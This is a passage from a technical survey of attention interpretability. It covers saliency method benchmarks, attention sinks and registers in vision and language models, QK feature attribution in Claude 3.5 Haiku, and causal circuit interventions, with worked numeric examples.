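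Rollout was the most stable method under small changes to the image, but its maps were nearly flat, so there was little in them to change. Grad-CAM's high scores also overstated how precisely it located objects. On three networks, the highest point of its map fell inside the box around the object every time, but only 51 to 60 percent of the map's total weight lay within the object's exact outline.

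One popular measure, faithfulness correlation, changes random groups of pixels and checks whether the output changes most for the groups with the highest scores on the map. Its averages for all methods and networks were between −0.072 and 0.085. A statistical test found no significant difference among the 11 methods that run on every network (p = 0.57). These tests used the measure's usual settings, except for fewer repetitions, and other settings might work better.

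*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) combines three checks for medical models that process both images and text. It compares each heatmap's overlap with the marked abnormality to its overlap with shifted or randomly placed boxes, scores the heatmap against radiologists' outlines, and covers patches of the image to see whether the highlighted ones affect the output. Every model of this kind failed at least one check. Classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, so it is possible to pass them.

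### Comparisons on text

Methods often disagree on other data too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

*ICE* (2026) compares attention with gradients on seven language models in six languages. On French text with LFM2, gradients scored 73.4 percent for faithfulness and attention scored 59.6 percent. On German text with Qwen, attention scored slightly higher than gradients, at 82.7 percent versus 80.4 percent. The results also depended on how the test altered the text, so no single method is a safe default.

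Attention scores depend on how the weights are combined. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether open language models can help explain closed ones, reports that average and maximum attention scores correlated fairly well, but rollout scores had almost no correlation with either (r² of at most 0.054). Two models can also have nearly the same heatmap and still use the highlighted words differently. In the same paper, average attention was very similar from one model to another (r² between 0.75 and 0.98), but altering the input changed the models' outputs by similar amounts in different directions.

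Attention weights did well as explanations in a test on machine translation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) extracted attribution maps from trained translation models and fed them into the attention of a smaller student model. They reasoned that a better explanation should help the student more. Across three language pairs, the most helpful maps came from attention weights, layer gradients multiplied by activations, and value zeroing, which removes a token's value vector and measures how much the other tokens' vectors change. Most other gradient methods helped less.

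The design may favour attention, because the student receives every map through its own attention mechanism. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained a separate transformer to reproduce the maps and found that it learned attention maps most easily. The student's gains may therefore partly reflect how well a map suits a transformer rather than how faithful it is to the model it came from.

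## Attention sinks and the attention maps of vision models

Attention maps became popular in computer vision after a network trained without labels produced maps that outlined objects. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, the method used to train that network.

### Object outlines without labels

DINO trains two copies of the same vision transformer, a student and a teacher. It takes two large crops of each image and several small ones. The student processes all of them, but the teacher processes only the large ones. Each network turns a crop into a probability distribution over a list of categories that have no meaning in advance. The student learns to match the teacher's distribution for a different crop of the same image, by minimising

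loss = −Σ P_teacher log P_student

For example, the student may get a crop that shows only a dog's ear while the teacher gets most of the dog. To match the teacher, the student has to learn how parts relate to the whole.

Gradients change only the student. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

teacher ← λ × teacher + (1 − λ) × student

λ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1, so the teacher is a slowly changing average of the student's past weights. The student could also match the teacher if both gave every image the same output. To prevent this, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores to keep one category from dominating, and sharpens the teacher's distribution to keep it from becoming uniform.

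Each head in DINO's last layer produces a map of how strongly the class token, which gathers information from the whole image, attends to each patch. Caron and colleagues kept the most attended patches that together held 60 percent of the weight, and measured the intersection over union (IoU) between this region and object outlines drawn by people. The best head of a small DINO model scored 45.9 percent. The same architecture scored 27.3 percent after training with labels and 22.0 percent with random weights, so an untrained network reaches nearly half of DINO's score.

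*Teaching Matters* (2022) found that three other methods that train without labels produce outlines with overlap comparable to DINO's. *ViTAMINS* (2026) still uses last-layer maps to show that its method separates objects from the background. A high overlap shows that the attention layer has information about where objects are, but not that a map explains a decision, because DINO's training involves no decision about objects.

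The current model in this line is Meta's DINOv3, which has 7 billion parameters. *UltraBench 2* (2026) used it as a strong baseline for ultrasound images and reports that it was trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) found that the outputs for individual patches got worse during long training runs of large models. They noticed this on similarity maps, which colour each patch by the cosine between its output and that of one chosen patch. These maps don't use attention weights. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, keeps the similarities between all pairs of patches close to those of an earlier teacher.

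DINOv2, the version in between, produced good patch outputs, but its attention maps had bright specks on empty background. Language models have a similar problem, whose cause is easier to see.

### Why a head needs somewhere to attend

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LLaMA and other common language models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 percent of heads. Other sinks include punctuation marks and, in vision transformers, background patches.

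The usual explanation for attention sinks is that the softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one, even when the head has nothing useful to add. Suppose a head links verbs to their objects, and the current word is not a verb. If the head spread its weight evenly, it would add the average of all the value vectors to the residual stream. It can avoid this by giving most of the weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

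For example, suppose a text has a first token and two words, whose value vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2).

| Weights | First token's value | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0, 0) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | (0, 0) | (0.04, 0.04) |
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

When the sink's value vector is zero, the head adds almost nothing, even though the sink receives 96 percent of the attention weight. Changing the value to (1, 1) leaves the heatmap the same, but the head now adds a substantial vector to every token that attends this way. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case a no-op and the second a broadcast.

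They also proved that a no-op needs a short value vector. If a head puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on one token, its output has length at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then the length of the sink's value is at most

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

In the no-op example, ε is 0.04, δ is about 0.057 and V is 2, so the limit is about 0.14.

Fesser and colleagues found both no-op and broadcast sinks in the largest DINOv2 model. Many sinks in the early and middle layers were no-ops, with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Others, in deeper layers, were broadcast sinks, which had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector at every position. Interventions on pretrained vision transformers supported the distinction. Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero hardly changed the final patch outputs, but replacing it with an ordinary one did. The outputs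 were also sensitive to removing the contribution of broadcast sinks.

If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, giving them another way to do so should reduce their use of sinks. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which adding a gate to each head's output cut average attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that gates eliminated the detectable no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcast sinks.

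### Massive activations and their origin

In many language models, the sink token also has massive activations, the extreme values that confound sparse autoencoders. These can make a head's input at that token nearly the same whatever the text. Suppose the residual stream at the first token is (3000, 1, 2) for one text and (3000, −2, 1) for another. The normalisation step before attention divides each vector by its root mean square, about 1,732, which gives roughly (1.73, 0, 0) in both cases. The head therefore computes almost the same key and value for both texts. Training can give that key a high dot product with many queries and bring that value close to zero.

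Researchers disagree about how massive activations arise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced them to one layer in each model studied. In Qwen3-4B, the normalisation step before that layer's MLP enlarges the first token more than the others, and the MLP then enlarges it much further. The residual stream carries the enlarged activation to later layers, and attention sinks appear in the next layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also locates the origin in an MLP but proposes a different mechanism, and argues that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models.

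In another account, attention sinks lead to massive activations during training, rather than the other way round. In a model that reads from left to right, many later tokens attend to the first one, so the first token collects gradients from all of them. This "gradient sink" may drive its activations to extremes. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a test in which weakening the gradients that flow through the value vectors shrank the massive activations but left the attention sinks in place, so a model can have sinks without massive activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) finds that gates weaken the same gradients, and that a gated version of the small model Pythia-410M had both weaker sinks and smaller massive activations.

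*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* also supports a third view, that the extreme values come from the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) rather than the architecture. This would help explain why they occur in particular coordinates and not along arbitrary directions.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the order in which massive activations and the sink appear across a trained model's layers need not match the order in which they developed during training. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. This order fits the single-layer account but can't rule out the gradient account. The paper also reports experiments that held the three largest coordinates at zero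 or at their typical values, and concludes that whether massive activations cause the sink depends on the architecture.

### Background patches and registers

The bright specks in DINOv2's maps are sinks too. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that about 2 percent of patches had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches mostly lay in uniform background. They appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of the training. Models trained with labels or captions also had them, though the original DINO did not.

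A linear probe could identify the position of an ordinary patch 41.7 percent of the time, but that of an outlier patch only 22.8 percent of the time. From a single outlier patch, however, a probe could identify the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1 percent of the time, compared with 17.1 percent for an ordinary patch. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. A heatmap that highlights a patch of sky may therefore reflect information about the aircraft.

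The solution was to add a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discard them at the end. This removed the outliers from the patches and made the maps smooth. LOST, a method that finds objects without labels, improved from 35.3 to 55.4 percent on one dataset when it used DINOv2 with registers. Cleaner maps don't always help, though. With OpenCLIP, a model trained on captions, the score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1 percent.

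Registers originally required training a new model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP seemed to drive the outliers. Editing such neurons could move the outliers to any patch, or to an extra, untrained token outside the image. Moving them to the extra token cleaned the maps and left accuracy about the same. Setting the neurons to zero instead lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20 percent, so the model needs the outliers somewhere.

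Registers also don't stop the computation that the sinks perform. In a DINOv2 model with registers, Fesser and colleagues found that most of the sink attention had moved to the registers, which included both no-op and broadcast sinks. The attention map of the image improves because this attention no longer goes to image patches.

### Sinks in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images, and many methods use their attention maps to infer which parts of an image the model relied on. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (October 2026) studied ten of these models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times its equal share of the attention and lay outside the object in question. In seven of the models, these sinks received between 24 and 81 percent of all attention to the image.

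The sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the model's text sink, the text token that receives the most attention. When Zhang and colleagues gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens drew 91 to 97 percent of the attention to the image. Tokens given random keys of the same length drew at most 9 percent.

They then removed the sinks by reducing each key's component in that direction to the median for the image, without changing queries or values. In four models with strong sinks, the attention those sinks had received went back to the text sink. Accuracy changed by at most three points, and the probabilities for the first word of the answer hardly changed. The attention map changed a great deal. Before the edit, the most attended image token was never on the object in question, and afterwards it was on the object in 16 to 72 percent of images.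 The object had not gained attention in these images, but the sinks no longer ranked above it.

The Gemma-4 models were an exception. Most of their layers can attend only to nearby tokens and can't reach the text sink, so a few image tokens serve as sinks instead. These tokens have values of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output without cleaning the map. The same edit can therefore disrupt one model but not another, and you can't tell which from the heatmap alone.

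### A robot policy

Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, ran into the same problem while debugging a model that controls a simulated robot. They wanted to see which parts of its three camera images the robot's actions depended on, but the same few patches showed high attention in every camera and every frame. The twelve most attended patches received 31.9 percent of all attention to the images. The cause was in the position embeddings, the vectors that tell the model where each patch is. One had a length of 313, compared with an average of 22.

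Larchenko and colleagues added registers for each camera, extra tokens elsewhere in the model, and a learned sink in every attention layer. The new registers did not become attention sinks on their own, so partway through training the team copied the position embeddings of the most attended cells into the registers and replaced each original embedding with the average of its neighbours. The attention maps then highlighted the grippers and objects, such as a bag of popcorn that the robot was reaching for. The team did not test the changes separately and has no evidence that they made the robot succeed more often. It also did not check whether the highlighted objects determined the robot's actions.

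### What a map can be used for

An attention map can help locate a relevant region even if it explains the answer poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested this by cropping the most attended region when a model became uncertain and showing the model the enlarged crop. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, crops from cleaned maps raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 points, compared with 2.9 for crops from raw maps. For Qwen3-VL-8B on one benchmark, crops from raw maps missed the object 78 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for crops from cleaned maps.

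More attention to the right part of an image does not necessarily improve the model's answer. When Zhang and colleagues redirected the attention freed from the sinks to the image, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed the same. The enlarged crops probably helped because they gave the model detail it had lost when it first processed the image at a lower resolution.

Attention maps are also useful for debugging. In the robot's case, a pattern that never changed pointed to a fault in the position embeddings. Before claiming that a highlighted region influenced an answer, researchers should at least check the lengths of the value vectors and test the claim with an intervention.

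## Why an attention head looks where it does

Attention maps show where a head attends, but not why it attends to one token rather than another, which is often the most important part of a computation. For example, a language model might answer a multiple-choice question by copying the letter of one option. The copying is simple, but we still need to explain how a head comes to attend to the right option.

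### The score as a sum over feature pairs

A head's QK circuit determines where it attends, and its OV circuit determines what it copies from there. Let x_q be the residual stream at the position that attends, and x_k the stream at a position it might attend to. The query is W_Q x_q and the key is W_K x_k. Leaving out the division by √d, the attention score is their dot product:

score = (W_Q x_q)ᵀ(W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

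After the softmax, the head multiplies W_OV x_k by the attention weight and adds the result to the stream at the attending position. W_OV combines the value matrix with the head's output matrix. So the attending position affects how much the head copies from x_k, but not what it copies.

The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x_q when x_k is fixed, and the other way round. If either vector is a sum, the score therefore splits into a sum as well. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies such sums:

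x_q = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b + e_q
x_k = Σ gⱼdⱼ + b + e_k

Here dᵢ is a dictionary direction, fᵢ and gⱼ are the values of the latents at the two positions, b is the SAE's constant, and e_q and e_k are the parts it failed to reconstruct. Multiplying out gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ) + terms with b + terms with e

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call this QK attribution. Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the attending position with one at the attended position.

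Suppose a head could attend from the word "Aunt" to the name "Sally", and two features are active at each position. The table shows the product of the two values and a made-up number for dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ.

| Feature at "Aunt" | "First name", value 1 | "Name of an aunt or uncle", value 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "A name comes next", value 2 | 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 | 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 |
| "Aunt", value 1 | 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 |

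The feature pairs add 4.1 to the score, and 3 of that comes from the pair "aunt" and "name of an aunt or uncle". In a real case with 40 active features at each position, one score has 1,600 feature pairs, so researchers sort them by size and examine the largest.

### Aunt Sally

A transformer has many heads, and most of them have nothing to do with any particular output. Kamath and colleagues therefore also measured how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph. In the earlier graphs, which used transcoders, one feature could influence another through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, they trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. For a source feature with value a_s and direction v_s, and a target feature with value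 a_t and direction v_t, the head loading of head h is

loading = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV v_s) × (h's attention weight from target to source)

If the values are 3 and 2 and the number in brackets is 0.5 for each of two heads, the head with an attention weight of 0.9 has a loading of 3 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.7, and the head with a weight of 0.1 has a loading of 0.3. With this method, attributions through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

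Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is an example of induction, in which the model predicts that a repeated token will be followed by the same token as before. Induction heads attend from the repeated token to the one that followed it last time. This requires the stream at "Sally" to contain information about the word before it, so the computation takes two steps.

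1. At "Sally", some heads attend to the "Aunt" just before it, and turn an "Aunt" feature there into a "last token was Aunt" feature at "Sally". The main interaction is between "first name" features at "Sally" and features at "Aunt" for titles that precede a name, such as "Mr.".
2. At the second "Aunt", induction heads attend to "Sally" and copy the name. Their scores combine two rules of thumb, one that favours any name and one that favours names of aunts and uncles.

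To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with the highest loadings, roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. They scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in those heads' QK circuits, so the OV circuits could still copy everything. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers suspect that the edit has to cover so many heads because later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, fewer than half as many edits were enough for the same effect.

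In a variant of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads follow two rules in parallel. "Mary" features interact with "token after Mary" features, and "name of an aunt or uncle" features interact with each other, but the two groups interact only weakly. The bias also interacts with features for names in general, so these heads favour names regardless of context.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports a similar result from splitting a model's weights, instead of its activations, into components. In one induction head, attention depended mostly on a "names" component on the query side and a "token followed a name" component on the key side. Editing both components removed the induction pattern entirely. In both studies, the heads match broad categories as well as, or instead of, matching the exact word as in the textbook account of induction.

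### Choosing the correct answer

The method also helped explain how Haiku answers the question "In what year did World War II end?" with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. An earlier attribution graph showed only that the output "B" came from the letter B in the prompt. The QK attributions show that the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features at option B. Part of the attention score comes from the bias on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Another part appears only when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer.

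Kamath and colleagues then weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and in two further runs added them to option A or option C. These interventions changed the model's answer, which supports the claim that the features determine which letter the heads copy. The experiment doesn't show how the model recognises 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but reconstruction errors hide the rest of the path.

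Kamath and colleagues found that when Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and another set does so if they clash. "Yellow" and "banana" features raise the attention score in the first set and lower it in the second, while "red" and "banana" features do the opposite. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence of the more expected method, in which Haiku would work out the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question.

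The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, again without any clear sign that the model first computes the sum. A feature for numbers that are 5 apart was enough for this check.

### What the sum leaves out

The attribution explains a token's score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 4.1 and the only other token has 1.1. The softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 0.95. If the text also contains "Mary" with a score of 4.1, the weight of "Sally" falls to 0.49, although every term in its own score is unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can compute the attributions for every competing token, but they have to search by hand for the ones that matter.

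Competition of this kind seems to be common. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) turned feature pairs into rules. One such rule is that "English" becomes more likely when a Canadian city is followed later by "speaks". "Montreal" can work against that rule by drawing attention away from the other city and lowering the score for "English". They found suppression like this for over a quarter of the attention features in the first layer of GPT-2 small. A labeller who sees only texts that activate a feature would easily miss this suppression, because those texts usually don't contain the suppressing word.

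Position is also missing from the Aunt Sally analysis. If a text mentions several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, but the feature pairs don't explain how. Many current models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so W_QK changes with the distance between the tokens.

The terms with e_q and e_k contain whatever the SAE missed. The named terms are only as reliable as the SAE's latents, many of which change from one training run to the next. The interventions are therefore stronger evidence than the lists of feature pairs, though they cover only a few prompts.

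### Heads on ordinary text

A head that does one thing on a chosen prompt may do something else on most text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built *HeadVis*, a tool that shows a head's attention across a large collection of texts, along with its QK and OV attributions. They used it on heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One head was already known from a study of how the model decides where to break a line. It attends from one line break to an earlier one and helps compute the line's width. On ordinary text it also does two unrelated things. It attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the first (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776"). The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that it is polysemantic.

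When Luger and colleagues tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly between the two parts of the year only for 1000 to 1986. Examples and attributions had both suggested that it did so for the whole range. A description that holds for every input is much harder to find than one that fits a set of examples, and researchers have managed it mainly for tiny models, such as one that outputs the largest number in a list.

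The head that picks answers to multiple-choice questions also has a broader role. None of the texts that activated it most was a multiple-choice question. It seems to attend to whatever content the model has marked as relevant, such as the sentiment of a text or the next speaker in a dialogue, and to copy it. Features for these kinds of relevance are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single general function, but they have no description of it precise enough to test.

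A third head, the hardest to understand, attends between places and people with no obvious pattern. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in one country, though one is foreign. In 98 percent of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. By chance, this would happen in 20 percent.

The head's weights suggest that it picks out the foreign city mainly by giving domestic cities low scores. With the averages subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. The softmax then gives the foreign city the attention that the domestic ones lose. Countries and their own cities have a positive cosine in the residual stream, so the head's matrices reverse the sign.

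When Luger and colleagues went back to ordinary text, however, many examples still did not fit this pattern, and some weren't about places at all. In one text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attended with a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in a phrase about having a laugh. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08, as expected if the head avoids matching countries. But when the other 51 African countries were substituted, the median weight was only 0.27, so a mismatch between countries can't be the whole explanation.

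Someone who had tested this head only on the 185 sentences would probably have called it a detector of foreign cities. The interventions on multiple-choice questions carry the same risk. They can show what a head does in one task, but a label based on that task can be wrong for most of the text the head processes.

### Whether a head is the right unit

One function may be spread over several attention heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained sparse features to imitate an attention layer and let each feature move between tokens through its own mixture of heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They took this as evidence that attention features spread across heads. Luger and colleagues also suspect this, but know of no confirmed example in a real language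 model.

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces a model's attention heads with a larger number of simpler learned ones. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combines it with transcoders to trace induction through a two-layer transformer. *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, on the website Neuronpedia, offers similar tracing graphs for the larger Qwen3-1.7B and shows which feature pairs contribute most to each attention score. Each Lorsa head still has a complicated QK circuit, and a broad behaviour such as copying is split across many heads. As with transcoders, the accuracy of an explanation depends on how well the replacement imitates the original.

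### Comparing matching and mismatched keys

Some methods find the features in a QK circuit without an SAE. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start with a property that the researcher names, such as the category of a word. For each query q they collect keys k⁺ that match it in this property and keys k⁻ that don't, with everything else held as equal as possible. They then compute

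ΔC = average of q k⁺ᵀ − average of q k⁻ᵀ

For example, let every query and key have two coordinates, category and position, each equal to 1 or −1. In matching pairs the categories are equal, so their product averages 1. In mismatched pairs it averages −1. If the positions are somewhat correlated, with an average product of 0.4 in both groups, that part cancels:

| | Category of key | Position of key |
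|---|---|---|
| Category of query | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0 |
| Position of query | 0 | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 |

Only the category remains. In real heads the property won't lie along one coordinate. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions ranked by strength, still shows which directions ΔC uses and how many.

Lee and colleagues checked the method on small attention heads trained to match two known properties. It recovered the correct number of dimensions when the head had enough dimensions for both properties, but failed when the head had to store them in superposition. In Llama 3.1 8B, they studied heads that pick out the items of one category from a list. Five categories, including fruits and animals, took up one dimension each. Swapping the keys' components in this five-dimensional space moved far more attention from one category to another than swapping random components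 did. Some attention stayed where it was, so the heads must use other features too.

They also gave the model a list of items and their boxes, then asked questions such as which box the jam is in. The heads used the item's identity, represented in 9 or 10 dimensions, and its place in the list, represented in 2 or 3. Changing both moved most of the attention to another box. The method can also measure how much of an attention score the named properties leave unexplained. But it finds only properties that someone thought to compare, and the model may divide the information differently.

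### Singular vectors

Singular value decomposition also works on W_QK itself. It gives

score = Σ σₖ (x_q · uₖ)(vₖ · x_k)

where uₖ and vₖ are the k-th pair of directions and σₖ is its strength. A head with queries of length 64 has at most 64 of these terms, and they need no labels and no training. The question is whether they mean anything. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, prove that they do in a simple case. If a head learns to attend exactly when one feature is present in the query token and another in the key token, W_QK ends up with a single pair of directions. These point along the two features if the model's features are spread evenly in all directions.

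Singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, so several features can match them only if those features are nearly perpendicular too. In a toy model that learned its features and attention head together, the features that mattered for the head moved apart until they were nearly perpendicular.

Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory in real models: if singular vectors match features, a few terms should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the rest. They looked at heads in Pythia-160M that help the model work out which of two people receives something, and found that one to four terms were typically enough. This concentration disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept every σₖ the same, so it isn't merely due to a few large σₖ. The result is still only indirect evidence that singular vectors match features. The theory also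 explains less about heads that respond to more features than they have dimensions, and the head that attends to many kinds of relevant content may well be one of them.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), builds a tracing method called ACC++ on the same decomposition. ACC++ splits the output of every earlier component along the singular vectors of the head under study. It then removes the most important pieces one at a time, recalculating the softmax over all tokens, until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. Recalculating the softmax accounts for the competition between tokens, which QK attribution leaves out. ACC++ handles rotary embeddings by applying the rotation to the tokens first.

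On the same kind of sentence, ACC++ reduced the average graph for Gemma 2 2B to 215 edges, from 7,086 with its predecessor. A language model then wrote a label for each piece. The label fitted the piece's strongest examples significantly better than it fitted random text for 63 percent of the pieces in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma 2 2B. This is a weak test, and the share that passed was lowest in the largest of the three models.

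### Training a model to attend less

All these methods take the model as it is, with attention spread over a great many connections. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead retrain the model to use fewer. They add a gate to each connection between two tokens, which is open with probability

σ(qᵢ · kⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−qᵢ · kⱼ))

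The gate is open 98 percent of the time if the dot product is 4, and 2 percent of the time if it is −4. The head multiplies each attention weight by its gate, so a closed gate removes the connection completely. Penalising the softmax weights directly would leave many small but not zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a target. The pressure to close gates increases as long as the loss is below that target.

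GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its connections, far fewer than one per token in each head, while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, a larger model, kept 0.44 percent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. A head can close all its gates when it has no information to add, so it no longer needs an attention sink.

The explanations were much smaller for the sparse model. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one to account for 90 percent of GPT-2's preference for the right letter in a copying task. In the sparse model's attribution graphs, the average edge depended on 16.1 times fewer token pairs within heads and 3.4 times fewer heads.

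For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The features for "opposite" mainly affected the keys of these heads. In Haiku, Kamath and colleagues had found that "opposite" features acted on the queries. When they weakened these features in a French version of the prompt, the model produced synonyms of "small". The two models may therefore produce opposites somewhat differently.

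The same could be true of a model before and after sparse training. Draye and colleagues also trained the sparse model to match the original's output probabilities, but the same outputs can come from different computations. A sparse circuit therefore explains the retrained model. That is enough for someone who can use the retrained model in place of the original, but for anyone else the explanation is a hypothesis that still has to be tested on the original.

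## Testing explanations by intervention

An explanation of a network's internals can be tested causally if it predicts the output after a particular edit to them. For example, if twelve attention heads produce an answer, replacing the outputs of all the other heads should leave that answer unchanged. If a head uses certain features to identify the correct option, moving those features to another option should change the answer, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Vig and colleagues used such edits in 2020 to trace gender bias through the layers of a transformer, as cited by Asiaee (2026) in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*.

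### Circuits and how researchers find them

A network can be drawn as a graph, with a node for each component, such as a neuron or an attention head, and an edge wherever one component feeds another. A circuit is a part of this graph that connects the input to the output and is thought to produce a particular behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which its output differs from the whole network's. An error of zero shows that the outputs match only on the inputs tested, though verifiers can sometimes certify a circuit for every input in a region.

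Many studies use sentences such as "Ann and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Ann". This task is called indirect object identification. Even in GPT-2 small, the graph has 32,491 edges, far too many for anyone to try every combination, so researchers usually take a shortcut:

1. Choose some prompts and a measure of the behaviour, such as the score for "Ann" minus the score for "Tom".
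2. Replace the value on each edge and rank the edges by how much the measure changes. Gradients can estimate this without a separate run for each edge.
3. Keep the highest-ranked edges and replace the values on all the rest. Report the smallest set that keeps the measure within a chosen tolerance.

Like removing heads one at a time, this ranking can miss components that back each other up.

### Choosing the replacement value

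Later layers always need some number from a component, so "removing" it means giving it another value. Suppose a model answers "Ann" if the following score is positive and "Tom" if it is negative:

score = c + n − 5

Component c is 5 on every prompt. Component n is 2 when the right answer is Ann and −2 when it is Tom, and the two cases are equally common. On a prompt where Ann is right, the score is 2. The table shows how this score changes when we replace one component.

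| Component replaced | With zero | With its mean | With its value on a "Tom" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| n | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Replacing c with zero makes it look essential, although it carries no information about the names. Replacing it with its mean or with its value from a "Tom" prompt makes it look irrelevant. Replacing n with zero or its mean erases the information about the names and leaves a tie, while replacing it with its value from a "Tom" prompt reverses the answer.

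None of these choices is always right. Replacing component n with zero or its mean gives the network a value that never occurs in ordinary use. Using a value from another prompt avoids this, but n would look irrelevant if Ann were also the right answer there. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, point out that swapping the names and changing the sentence template can make different heads seem necessary.

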